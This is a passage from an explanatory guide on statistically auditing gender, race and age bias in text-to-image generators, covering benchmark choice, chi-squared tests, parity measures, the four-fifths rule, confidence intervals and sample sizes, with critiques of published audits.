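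Job titles cause a similar problem because they don't always match one official category. Gupta and Brown compared their Stable Diffusion images with US labour statistics, which have no single category for "cleaner". Women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners and about 89% of maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average of 46%. The four models drew 8–20% women, which is below all three figures by 9 to 81 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. For "scientist", the official figure of 48% women combines physicists (about 20%) with psychologists (about 75%). The model that drew the most women scientists drew 18%, which is far below the combined figure but close to the figure for physicists.

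Age categories may not match either. Gandhi and colleagues judged whether each generated person looked under 50, but the US data divide ophthalmologists at 55. In their study, 82% of the generated people looked under 50, while 46% of US ophthalmologists are under 55. The generated people still look younger than the real workforce despite the mismatch, because the share of real ophthalmologists under 50 cannot exceed 46%.

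### The dispute over benchmarks

The argument for workforce share is that a picture of an occupation should not mislead people about who does the job. This benchmark suits a textbook or news report meant to show a profession as it is. It also depends on the country, because medical workforces differ so much. Men are 62% of US physicians but 47% of the specialty doctors in the NHS England data used by *Seeing Is Believing?*, an audit with 20 images per specialty. The US figure is a natural choice for Lee and colleagues, who put "in the United States" in every prompt.

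The main objection to using workforce statistics as the benchmark is that they record the results of past exclusion. A generator that matches them perfectly will keep showing girls that most surgeons are men for as long as the imbalance lasts. Gandhi and colleagues therefore distinguish fidelity to the current workforce from what they call "representational equity", which matters when images shape people's sense of who belongs in a profession. They recommend choosing the benchmark according to the picture's purpose. A recruitment leaflet could reasonably show more women than a report on staffing.

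Equal shares require no labour data, so they can be applied to prompts such as "someone" or "a person laughing". But they are harder to define for ethnicity than for a two-way gender label. The target for each group is 25% of the images with four categories and 20% with five, so an auditor can change it just by splitting or merging categories. Equal shares also make little sense for some prompts, such as those that specify a surname. Few people would call a generator biased for drawing mostly Asian people when asked for someone named Chen. Mucher and colleagues used surname prompts, including Chen, and compared the results with US Census data on who has those names.

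The two benchmarks can also support opposite conclusions about a whole field of occupations. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared images of 151 occupations from five models with German employment statistics. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five models produced a lower share of men than the German workforce has. The paper found no sign that the models exaggerated the imbalance in German employment, whereas earlier work had found exaggeration relative to US statistics. Compared with equal shares, all five models were still clearly skewed. The 151 occupations matched Germany's broader job categories only approximately, so small differences from the workforce should be treated with caution.

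World population is the most natural benchmark when a prompt names neither a place nor an occupation. OpenAI made it a goal even for prompts that name an occupation. In July 2022, it announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* a technique to make images "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified no race or gender. About 18 months later, Lee and colleagues' images from the same generator were 21% women and 90% White. Their prompts named the United States, but 21% is far below women's share of both the world's population and US physicians.

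World population is a poor standard for most occupations, however. It includes children, so a generator that matched the world's ages would show some doctors as children. It also has no official racial breakdown, so Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, constructed one by assigning most countries' entire populations to a single racial group, with census adjustments for mixed countries such as the United States and Canada. Their estimate of about 11% White is rough, but it is good enough to show that a generator with more than 80% White faces is far from matching the world population.

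The best survey evidence so far suggests that people want AI-generated images to show gender proportions close to the real ones. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, recruited 719 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants estimated the share of men or women in six groups, including chief executives, nurses and thieves. Each then saw 11 pictures of ten people from one of those groups, containing from zero to ten women, and judged which proportion was appropriate.

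About 26% of participants chose exactly the gender proportion they had estimated for real life. Only 5% chose equal numbers for a group they believed was unequal, and 12% wanted the less common gender as the majority. Another 14% wanted only the more common gender, perhaps because they were looking for a typical example rather than a cross-section. Most of the rest chose a proportion on the same side of 50% as their estimate. The 26% figure probably understates support for realism, because participants had answered 15 questions about statistics and may have forgotten their own estimates.

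Participants were matching their own beliefs about the world, so the survey offers only qualified support for using official statistics. They also did not always want a perfect match. On average, they estimated that 80% of chief executives were men but preferred a share about 14 points lower, roughly halfway to equality. The study covered only gender in one country, and the researchers say that preferences cannot settle what is ethically right.

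Richter and Uhl also contributed to the review by Smith and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent. The review found that researchers seldom justify their choice of target, whether equal shares or real-world statistics, and argued that neither should be treated as a universal ideal. It also noted that a generator can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly, for instance by drawing its members less accurately. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), which describes a system for steering generators towards a chosen mix of people, also treats every target as a value judgement and asks developers to state theirs openly.

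Sensible auditors would therefore name their benchmark before generating any images and explain why it fits the intended use. Reporting a second benchmark is also worthwhile, because it shows which findings depend on the choice. In Lee and colleagues' data, all five platforms produce too few women by any of the three benchmarks. Firefly's ophthalmologists are 54% men, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the benchmark.

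### Why nearly every generator fails with 1,000 images

Wei and colleagues ran goodness-of-fit tests on a much larger scale. They generated 1,000 portraits with each of eight openly available models, four Western and four Chinese, using a prompt that asked only for a front-facing, photorealistic person. A face-analysis program labelled gender, age and race, and the team compared each distribution with the world's population. Of the 24 tests, 23 were significant at the 5% level. The table shows the results for gender, where the benchmark is 49.7% women.

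| Model | Women | Gap in percentage points | Chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus | 3.0% | −46.7 | 872.75 | below 0.001 |
| SANA | 95.1% | +45.4 | 824.14 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen | 12.7% | −37.0 | 547.91 | below 0.001 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 17.2% | −32.5 | 422.77 | below 0.001 |
| Hunyuan | 82.2% | +32.5 | 422.26 | below 0.001 |
| FLUX | 36.0% | −13.7 | 75.19 | below 0.001 |
| Kolors | 46.2% | −3.5 | 4.93 | 0.026 |
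| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | −2.5 | 2.52 | 0.11 |

The formula squares the gap, so it discards the direction. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew far too few women and Hunyuan far too many, but their statistics are almost identical. A report that gave only the statistic or the p-value would omit the most important fact about each model, which is whether it drew too few women or too many.

The two models at the bottom show that a small difference in counts can determine whether a result is significant. Kolors generated 462 images of women and Wan2.1 generated 472. Kolors is among the 23 models that failed the test and Wan2.1 is the only one that passed, although a direct comparison of the two gives p = 0.65. Kolors would also pass after a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests, which lowers the significance level to about 0.002. The other 22 results would remain significant.

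With only two categories, the goodness-of-fit statistic simplifies to

χ² = N × gap² / (b × (1 − b))

where N is the number of images, b is the benchmark share and the gap is written as a proportion, so that 2.5 points is 0.025. With a benchmark near 50%, the smallest gap that counts as significant is about 6.9 points with 200 images, 3.1 points with 1,000, 1 point with 10,000 and 0.3 points with 100,000. In Wei and colleagues' audit, the threshold of 3.1 points happens to lie between Wan2.1 and Kolors. If Wan2.1 had drawn the same 47.2% women in 2,000 images, it would have failed too, with p = 0.025.

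The null hypothesis is that a generator's underlying rate exactly equals the benchmark. No generator is likely to draw women at precisely 49.7%, and the benchmark is itself a rounded figure that changes from year to year. With enough images, the test will therefore reject almost any fixed benchmark, even if the discrepancy is trivial. Part of the discrepancy may also come from the face-analysis program. It labelled gender correctly in 99.2% of generated test images, so its mistakes alone could shift the measured share by a few tenths of a percentage point, which would be significant in a sample of 100,000.

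In a large audit, the p-value mostly reflects the sample size, so the conclusion should rest on the size of the gap. For gender, the gap in percentage points is enough. For attributes with several categories, Wei and colleagues also report a measure equivalent to the share of images that would have to change category to match the benchmark. For race, this share was 23% for both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen and 81% for Proteus. For age, it ranged from 40% to 67%. These differences are so large that no reasonable change in the significance level would affect the conclusion.

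Even a large gap can depend on the choice of benchmark. About 90% of Hunyuan's faces were Asian, which is far from the makeup of the world's population but close to that of China, where about 91% of people are Han Chinese. FLUX and SANA also came closer on race when Wei and colleagues compared them with the United States and Europe rather than the world. The age results barely changed with the benchmark. All eight models drew too many people aged 20 to 39 and too few older adults by both global and regional standards. A small gap may also appear with only one set of prompts. Kolors drew 46.2% women from the English prompt but only 0.3% from its Chinese translation.

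An auditor can also set a tolerance around a benchmark, like the five-point limit for the two Stable Diffusion versions. In one study in Smith and colleagues' review, generated images came within five points of US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations. For Wan2.1, the 95% confidence interval for the gap from the world's population runs from about 5.6 points too few women to 0.6 points too many. The difference is not significant in the goodness-of-fit test, but 1,000 images are not quite enough to establish that the model is within a five-point tolerance. With 2,000 images and the same 47.2% women, the interval would run from about 4.7 to 0.3 points too few, so Wan2.1 would be within the tolerance even though it differed significantly from the benchmark.

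## Parity differences and ratios in T2I-BiasBench

When the size of a gap matters more than its p-value, most auditors use the demographic parity difference, which subtracts one group's rate from another's, or the demographic parity ratio, which divides one by the other. The two measures can rank systems differently, and both are very imprecise when a group has only a few dozen images.

The benchmark *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, April 2026) used the parity difference to compare pictures of surgeons from four generators. Three were open models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two smaller ones, BK-SDM Base and Koala Lightning, which were trained to imitate larger models. The fourth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, served as a commercial baseline. The prompt was "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital."

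The team generated 100 images per prompt with each open model but 15 with Gemini. The paper reports 1,574 images in total for its five prompts, but its table adds up to 1,570. The missing images belong to other prompts, so the surgeon counts are complete. T2I-BiasBench has a results page that shows the four models side by side.

| Model | Men | Women | Unlabelled | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24 | 34 | 42 | 100 |
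| BK-SDM Base | 57 | 33 | 10 | 100 |
| Koala Lightning | 91 | 6 | 3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

These labels come from captions of about a sentence each, which an AI model wrote for the images. A program searched each caption for words such as "woman" and "man", and if it found neither, the image went into the unlabelled column. The program looked for female words first, so an image whose caption mentioned a male surgeon and a female nurse would apparently be counted as showing a woman. Operating theatres usually hold several people, so this may have made some of the counts wrong.

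### Two measures, each with two uses

Demographic parity means that an outcome is equally common in every group. If Y = 1 stands for the outcome and A for a person's group, the rate in group a is P(Y = 1 | A = a), the probability of the outcome for someone in that group. The two measures are

difference = highest group rate − lowest group rate

ratio = lowest group rate / highest group rate

Under parity, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.

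In a success audit, each rate comes from a separate group of images, so an extra success in one group does not change the other group's rate. In the invented chef's-uniform audit, the success rates are 85% and 60%, so the difference is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71.

In a representation audit, the auditor compares the shares of men and women within a single set of images. Jaiswal and colleagues define the parity difference as |p_a − p_b|, where p_a and p_b are the two shares. For BK-SDM, the difference is 0.57 − 0.33 = 0.24, and the ratio is 0.33 / 0.57 = 0.58. Because an image labelled as a man can't also count as a woman, a set that happens to contain more men usually contains fewer women, so the difference varies more than it would if the two shares came from separate sets of images.

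The two uses therefore need different standard errors. A standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary if the auditor repeated the audit, and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For a ratio, the auditor calculates the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and then converts it back. On the logarithmic scale, half and double are equally far from parity, and the converted interval cannot go below zero.

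| | Two separate groups | Two shares of one set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) | √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/N) |
| Standard error of the log ratio | √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂) | √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂) |

In these formulas, x₁ and x₂ are the two counts, p₁ and p₂ the two rates, n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the separate groups, and N the size of the single set. The variance (the squared standard error) of each log rate is 1/x − 1/n. In a single set, the dependence between the counts adds 2/N, which cancels the two −1/N terms and leaves 1/x₁ + 1/x₂.

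For BK-SDM, the natural logarithm of 33/57 is −0.547, with a standard error of √(1/33 + 1/57), or 0.219. The interval on the logarithmic scale is −0.547 ± 0.429, which converts back to a ratio between 0.38 and 0.89. The interval for the difference runs from 6 to 42 percentage points. Using the formulas for separate groups would make both intervals about a quarter too narrow, at 0.42 to 0.80 for the ratio and 11 to 37 points for the difference.

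All these intervals treat the 100 images as independent. The paper says the open models used "a fixed random seed". A single seed would have produced the same picture 100 times, so the seeds must have varied from image to image, but the paper doesn't explain how.

With more than two categories, an auditor also has to say which two rates a difference compares. Another of the benchmark's prompts was for a magazine cover showing "the most beautiful person in the world". The labels for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 74 White, 12 Black, 2 Asian, 1 Latine and 11 unknown. T2I-BiasBench's *Beauty Standards* results page for the model gives a parity difference of 0.48, the White share minus the combined share of all other labels, including unknown. The paper gives 0.57 for the same images, the White share minus the one-sixth each of six categories would have in an equal split. The highest share minus the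 lowest is 0.74, because two of the six categories, Middle Eastern and South Asian, had no images.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for a parity ratio is 0.8. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An employer who hired 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants would have a ratio of 0.70, below the threshold.

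Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on few people and is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. The agencies thus meant the threshold as a rule of thumb to use alongside a significance test.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that this opinion lacks the force of law. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but Title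 VII's own provisions on disparate impact would remain.

Computer scientists had adopted the rule as a test for algorithms, notably in a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) applied it to generated images in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*. The team worked at Runway, which makes image and video generators, and trained Stable Diffusion further on about 89,000 synthetic pictures of varied people to reduce its skew. They gave each version of the model 340 prompts that named no gender or ethnicity, generated ten images per prompt, and divided the share of women by the share of men.

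The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 31% women and 69% men, a women-to-men ratio of 0.45. Further training raised the ratio to 0.89 when the training captions named each person's gender and ethnicity, and to 1.57 when they did not. The paper's tables have no confidence intervals, but they are easy to approximate from the 3,400 images per version. If the images were independent, the interval would be about 0.42 to 0.48 for the original model and 0.83 to 0.95 for the version with a ratio of 0.89. An interval meant to cover other prompts too would be wider.

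Esposito and colleagues always put the group they expected to be disadvantaged in the numerator, and counted any ratio of at least 0.8 as a pass. The version with a ratio of 1.57 therefore passes, even though it drew only 0.64 men for every woman and would fail if the lower share were in the numerator. In another experiment, they trained a version only on pictures of dark-skinned people. It passed easily, with a dark-to-light ratio of 6.24, although only 13% of its images showed light-skinned people. The researchers call this "not an ideal outcome", so they did not rely on the threshold alone.

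A more basic difficulty is that generated images have no equivalent of an applicant pool. In hiring, each group's selection rate is the share of its own applicants who are hired, so an employer with few female applicants can satisfy the rule by hiring women and men at the same rate. When the ratio compares shares within one set of images, a value of 0.8 means that the smaller group makes up 44.4% of the people labelled, so the rule allows a deviation of only 5.6 percentage points from an equal split. An auditor who adopts it has chosen equal shares as the benchmark, perhaps without noticing. The US physicians in Lee and colleagues' workforce data, 37.7% of whom are women, would fail with a ratio of 0.61.

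BK-SDM's ratio of 0.58 is close to that of real physicians. Its interval, 0.38 to 0.89, excludes 1 but includes 0.8. The model therefore draws more men than women in this scene, but 100 images are too few to show that its underlying ratio is below four-fifths. About 176 would have been needed if the shares stayed the same. Koala's result is much clearer, with a ratio of 0.07 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.15. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, where women outnumbered men, the ratio is 0.71, which is below the threshold but not significantly different from 1.

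### Rare outcomes

The difference and the ratio diverge most when an outcome is rare. The following counts represent two hypothetical audits of image editors, each with 1,000 portraits per group.

| Outcome counted | Group A | Group B | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First editor, failures | 10 | 20 | 1 (−0.1 to 2.1) | 0.50 (0.24 to 1.06) |
| First editor, successes | 990 | 980 | 1 (−0.1 to 2.1) | 0.99 (0.98 to 1.00) |
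| Second editor, failures | 400 | 500 | 10 (5.7 to 14.3) | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.88) |

The second editor is ten times worse than the first by the difference in failures, but the first is worse by the ratio, since it fails twice as often for group B as for group A. Both descriptions are accurate. One extra failure per 100 portraits hardly matters if a failure is a minor nuisance, such as a uniform in the wrong colour, but group B has good reason to complain about getting twice as many if a failure means an insulting caricature.

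The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts failures or successes. For the same 2,000 edits, the first editor has a ratio of 0.50 for failures and 0.99 for successes, while the difference is one percentage point for both. The hiring rule applies to the favourable outcome, being selected, so an auditor following it should count successes. But a system that rarely fails will then nearly always pass, however unevenly its failures are distributed across groups.

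A ratio of rare outcomes is also very imprecise, because its standard error depends mainly on the smaller count and very little on the total number of images. Stable Diffusion's magazine covers showed 2 Asian people and 1 Latine person, a difference of one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5, with an approximate interval from 0.05 to 5.5. The approximation is unreliable with counts this small, and the interval can't be calculated when a count is zero, because the formula would divide by zero.

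### The missing plus or minus sign

Gemini's and Koala's images of surgeons are the most skewed by absolute difference, at 1.00 and 0.85. Gemini generated only women and Koala generated almost only men, but the absolute value |p_a − p_b| drops the sign that would distinguish them. The benchmark's composite bias score uses this difference, so it has the same defect. It runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more bias, and is 1.00 for Gemini and 0.76 for Koala.

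Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a signed measure for future work. The simplest is the share of women minus the share of men, which is +0.10 for Stable Diffusion, −0.24 for BK-SDM, −0.85 for Koala and +1.00 for Gemini. The benchmark's results page for Gemini proposes a different measure, |p_male − 0.5|, which it calls "directional" although it has no sign. This measure gives 0.50 for Gemini and 0.41 for Koala, so Gemini again looks worse and the reader still can't tell which group each model favours.

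Absolute values are useful in averages because signed differences can cancel out. Suppose 80% of the surgeons a generator draws are men and 80% of the nurses are women. The signed differences are −0.6 and +0.6, which average to zero and make a strongly stereotyped generator look balanced. The absolute differences average 0.6. An auditor can report the signed difference for each prompt, to show the direction of the bias, and use absolute values only in the overall average.

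T2I-BiasBench argues that Gemini's score of 1.00 is misleading because another measure, bias amplification, is 0.00 for the same images. Bias amplification is the sum of the distances between each category's share and an equal share. For the open models, the paper uses three categories: men, women and unknown. Gemini's result could be 0.00 only if "women" was the sole category, in which case an equal share is 100% and Gemini matches it. With the same three categories, Gemini would score 1.33, the highest possible value and worse than Koala's 1.15.

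Jaiswal and colleagues also interpret values above 1 as proof that a model exaggerates the bias in its training data, but the formula includes no information about training data. Koala's value of 1.15 shows that its surgeons are very unevenly divided among the three categories, but a training set with the same imbalance would give the same value.

### Forty-two surgeons without a gender label

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the best composite score for surgeons, at 0.06, compared with 0.20 for BK-SDM. It also had by far the most images without a gender label. According to the paper, surgical masks and gowns hid the gender of 42 surgeons, which lowered the score.

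The arithmetic partly supports this explanation. The published surgeon scores are the average of two terms, one of which is the absolute parity difference, although the paper's formula has a third term for stereotyped language. Women outnumbered men by ten, which is 0.10 of all 100 images but 0.17 of the 58 labelled ones, so counting the unlabelled images makes the gap look smaller.

The other term is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the images are spread over the categories. The term equals zero when every category has the same share. Since "unknown" counts as a third gender, the ideal result is one-third men, one-third women and one-third unlabelled. Stable Diffusion's 24, 34 and 42 are fairly close to that. A generator that drew 50 male surgeons, 49 female surgeons and one of unknown gender would score 0.17, nearly three times as bad as Stable Diffusion's score, even though it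 drew almost equal numbers of men and women.

The unlabelled images account for only part of the result. Recalculating the composite score from only the labelled images, with two categories, gives 0.10 for Stable Diffusion and 0.16 for BK-SDM. Stable Diffusion still ranks first, but its lead shrinks by more than half.

Leaving out the unlabelled images assumes that they contain the same mix of men and women as the rest. This could be wrong if, for example, the captioning model mentions gender more often for images of women. A more cautious approach is to calculate the difference twice, once as if every unlabelled surgeon were a man and once as if all were women.

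| Model | Women minus men, all images | Women minus men, labelled images only | Range if unlabelled surgeons could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | +0.10 | +0.17 | −0.32 to +0.52 |
| BK-SDM Base | −0.24 | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.14 |
| Koala Lightning | −0.85 | −0.88 | −0.88 to −0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

BK-SDM generated more men than women in its 100 images, whatever the gender of the unlabelled surgeons. Stable Diffusion could have generated a large majority of either men or women. Men could lead by as much as 0.32 in Stable Diffusion's images and by as little as 0.14 in BK-SDM's, which would reverse the models' ranking. It is unlikely that all 42 unlabelled surgeons were men, but the captions alone can't rule it out. Unlike confidence intervals, these ranges cover only the missing labels, not the random variation between images.

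The parity ratio avoids the denominator problem, because 24 / 34 is 0.71 however many other images there are. But an auditor who reports only the ratio makes the same assumption as one who drops the unlabelled images, and readers won't see that 42% of the images are unlabelled. Auditors should therefore report the number of unlabelled images beside either measure.

Jaiswal and colleagues recommend adding masks and similar clothing to prompts to reduce gender stereotypes, even though they say elsewhere that hiding gender is different from drawing men and women equally. The idea has some merit, because if viewers can't tell whether a surgeon is a man or a woman, they can't learn from the picture that surgeons are men. But the counts show only that 42 captions contained no gendered word, not that viewers couldn't tell. A caption that simply said "a surgeon" would count as unlabelled even if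 the face was in plain view. A person could check this in a few minutes by looking at the 42 pictures.

### Fifteen surgeons, all women

The usual formula for the standard error of the difference fails for Gemini, whose 15 surgeon images all show women. It gives √((1 + 0 − 1²)/15) = 0, so the interval has no width. That would mean Gemini never draws a man as a surgeon, which 15 images can't prove.

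Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a better method in 1934, usually called the exact interval. It uses the exact probability of each possible count to find which underlying shares are compatible with the result. If the underlying share of women is p, the probability of 15 women in 15 images is p¹⁵. The lower limit of the 95% interval is 78.2%, the share at which this probability equals 2.5%. The upper limit is 100%, because a generator that draws only women would always produce this result.

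If every picture shows either a man or a woman, the difference between their shares is 2p − 1, so the same limits give a difference between 0.56 and 1.00. The ratio of men to women is at most 0.28, well below four-fifths. Fifteen images are enough to show that Gemini, as the team used it, strongly favoured women for this prompt.

They would have been far less informative if the result had been less extreme. Suppose that 10 of the 15 surgeons had been women. The lower limit would then be 38%, the share of women at which 10 or more would appear in 2.5% of audits, and the upper limit would be 88%, the share at which 10 or fewer would. Because this range includes 50%, the auditor could not say which gender the generator favours.

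The main alternative is the interval that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. It contains every benchmark that a goodness-of-fit test would not reject at the 5% level. For 15 women in 15 images and a benchmark share b, the chi-squared statistic simplifies to 15 × (1 − b) / b, which reaches the critical value of 3.84 when b is 79.6%. Wilson's interval is therefore 80% to 100%. In general, for an observed share p in n images and with z = 1.96, the limits are

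(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms move the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep its width above zero even when p is 0 or 1. They become negligible as n grows.

| Result | Usual approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 women in 15 images | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% | 78% to 100% |
| 10 women in 15 images | 43% to 91% | 42% to 85% | 38% to 88% |

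The Clopper-Pearson interval covers the true share in at least 95% of repeated audits, whatever that share is, but its coverage is often above 95% and it is wider than it needs to be. Wilson's interval is narrower and its coverage is close to 95% on average, but it falls somewhat short for certain values of the true share. Wilson's is a sensible default for routine reporting, while the Clopper-Pearson interval suits the same high-stakes claims as the Bonferroni correction.

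Small samples also inflate absolute differences, which, like Cramér's V, can't be negative. A perfectly balanced generator would show an average absolute difference of about 0.08 in audits with 100 images and 0.21 in audits with 15. Comparing Gemini with the open models on this measure therefore puts Gemini at a disadvantage. This disadvantage doesn't matter for the surgeon images, because a balanced generator would draw 15 people of the same gender only about once in 16,000 audits, but it could easily produce a false ranking between two models with milder skews.

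The exaggeration increases with the number of groups, for the same reason that the widest of the six gaps between the hospital-image generators was exaggerated. If an image editor succeeded with 85% of portraits from each of four ethnic groups, audits with 20 portraits per group would still find an average gap of about 16 percentage points between the highest and lowest success rates.

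## Twenty images per medical specialty: power and the smallest detectable difference

Small groups exaggerate absolute gaps and also cause auditors to miss real ones. For *Seeing Is Believing?*, published in December 2025, Alice Hartley and James Fisher made 1,200 pictures of doctors in 30 specialties with two free generators, Microsoft Designer (which ran DALL-E 3) and Deep AI. Each generator produced 20 images per specialty, so many of their comparisons had only 20 images per group.

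The prompt was "Face of a(n)" followed by the name of the specialty. Both researchers classified every image as male, female or not classifiable, and settled disagreements by discussion. They dropped 25 images, some because a surgical mask hid the face and others because the head appeared as an X-ray of a skull. They compared the results with the gender of doctors recruited into NHS specialist training in England from 2021 to 2023.

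Women made up 21% of Microsoft Designer's doctors and 14% of Deep AI's. Overall, men made up 82% of the images but 47% of the recruits. Random error can't explain this 35-point gap, because the margin of error for 1,175 classified images is about 2 points either way if the images are independent. But the overall figure gives every specialty the same weight. According to NHS England's *Gender 2022 recruitment data* and *Gender 2023 recruitment data*, 8,907 men and women accepted training posts in general practice in those two years, about 34 times as many as in cardiology. Neither generator produced any images of women as general practitioners, so weighting the specialties by size would probably make the share of men in the images even higher.

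The results for individual specialties are much less certain, partly because each is based on 20 images and because the paper omits a step of the analysis.

### An unexplained transformation

Hartley and Fisher write that they "transformed" the image data "to allow for statistical analysis" before running chi-squared tests, but they don't say how. The titles of the three supplementary tables refer only to the number of images, the specialties with no women, and the differences between the images and the workforce. Hartley and Fisher offer the data on request.

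The transformation may have been harmless, but one possible version would invalidate the p-values. Suppose an auditor converts the image counts to percentages and scales them up to the size of the NHS cohort, so that both rows of the table have the same total. In 2022 and 2023, 84 women and 180 men accepted cardiology posts, so women were 31.8% of the 264 recruits. In an invented example, a generator draws 4 women among 20 cardiologists.

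| Invented cardiology images | Women | Total | Chi-squared against 84 of 264 recruits | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 4 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Scaled up to the cohort | 52.8 | 264 | 9.6 | 0.002 |

The percentages are the same in both rows, but the scaled version treats 20 images as if they were 264. The effect would be greater in general practice, where women were 54.8% of recruits. If a generator drew 10 women in 20 images, the p-value would be 0.67 with the real counts and below one in a billion with the counts scaled up to 8,907. The scaled result would depend mostly on how many doctors the NHS had hired.

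One published result suggests that the transformation did enlarge the samples. The paper reports that Deep AI drew a higher share of women than the NHS recruited in five specialties, with p < 0.0001. It lists dermatology and obstetrics and gynaecology among the specialties with too many women. Women were 77% of recruits in dermatology and 80% in obstetrics and gynaecology in 2022 and 2023, so even 20 women in 20 images would give a p-value of only about 0.02 in either specialty. If either is among the five and the p-value applies to each specialty separately, 20 images can't have produced it. Scaling the counts up to the size of the cohort could have, and so could treating percentages as counts out of 100. But if the p-value is for all five specialties together, the 100 images could have produced it without scaling.

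A table of raw counts would resolve this. Until one is available, it is safest to ignore the p-values for single specialties and work out how large a difference a test on 20 images could detect.

### What 20 images can show

The simplest benchmark is 50%. If a generator draws women and men equally often, the number of women in 20 images follows the same probabilities as the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. Five or fewer women would appear in 2.07% of audits, and 15 or more in another 2.07%. Counting six or 14 women as significant too would raise the total false-positive rate to 11.5%, so an exact test at the 5% level rejects equal shares only if the auditor finds at most five women or at least 15. A set of 14 men and six women, or 70% men, isn't significant.

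The power of this test depends on the generator's underlying share of women.

| Underlying share of women | Probability of a significant result with 20 images |
|---|---|
| 40% | 13% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 99% |

Auditors usually aim for a power of at least 80%. By that standard, 20 images can reliably detect a deviation from an equal split only if it is at least 30 percentage points. A generator that draws women 30% of the time would pass the test more than half the time.

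Extreme results are informative even with only 20 images per specialty. Neither generator produced any images of women as trauma and orthopaedic surgeons or as urologists. When none of 20 images show a woman, the exact 95% interval for the underlying share of women is 0% to 17%. With 40 images, it is 0% to 9%. Women were 21% of recruits in trauma and orthopaedic surgery, which is above both intervals, so the generators underrepresented women even in this heavily male field.

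Results near the benchmark are much harder to interpret. Microsoft Designer didn't differ significantly from NHS recruitment in cardiology (p = 0.9082), neurology (p = 0.1125) or plastic surgery (p = 1.000). Suppose it drew 6 women among 20 cardiologists, close to the workforce figure. The exact confidence interval would run from 12% to 54%, so the generator's true rate of drawing women could be less than half the NHS recruitment rate or considerably above it.

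Medical Independent's *AI images distort medical reality* (2026) describes an even smaller audit, in which the GP Sati Heer-Stavert used ChatGPT to make 24 headshots for the *British Medical Journal*, eight each of "NHS", "UK" and "US" doctors. With eight images and a benchmark of 50%, an exact test is significant only if all eight people have the same gender. With five images, even that wouldn't be enough, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

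### How many images an audit needs

Comparing two groups of images takes more data than comparing one group with a fixed benchmark, because both groups are subject to random error. For equal groups, a standard formula for the number of images in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the underlying rates the auditor wants to be able to tell apart and p̄ is their average. The first term comes from the significance level. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, calculated as if both groups had the rate p̄. The second term comes from the power. Observed gaps scatter around the true one, and 80% of them will clear the threshold if the true gap is 0.84 standard errors beyond it. For a power of 90%, the auditor replaces 0.84 with 1.28.

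The table applies the formula to a group with a rate of 50% and a second group with a higher rate. The last two columns give the power of smaller audits under the same approximation.

| Rates compared | Images per group for 80% power | Power with 20 per group | Power with 30 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 9% | 12% |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 25% | 35% |
| 50% and 80% | 39 | 51% | 69% |
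| 50% and 90% | 20 | 81% | 94% |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many images. With 30 images per group, an auditor would miss a difference between rates of 50% and 70% about two times in three, although most users would notice a difference that large.

The formula slightly overstates power for small groups. For the chef's-uniform audit, with 20 portraits per group and true rates of 85% and 60%, it gives a power of about 42%, but the exact test used there has a power of only 32%. With an exact test, the last row of the table would require about 25 images per group instead of 20.

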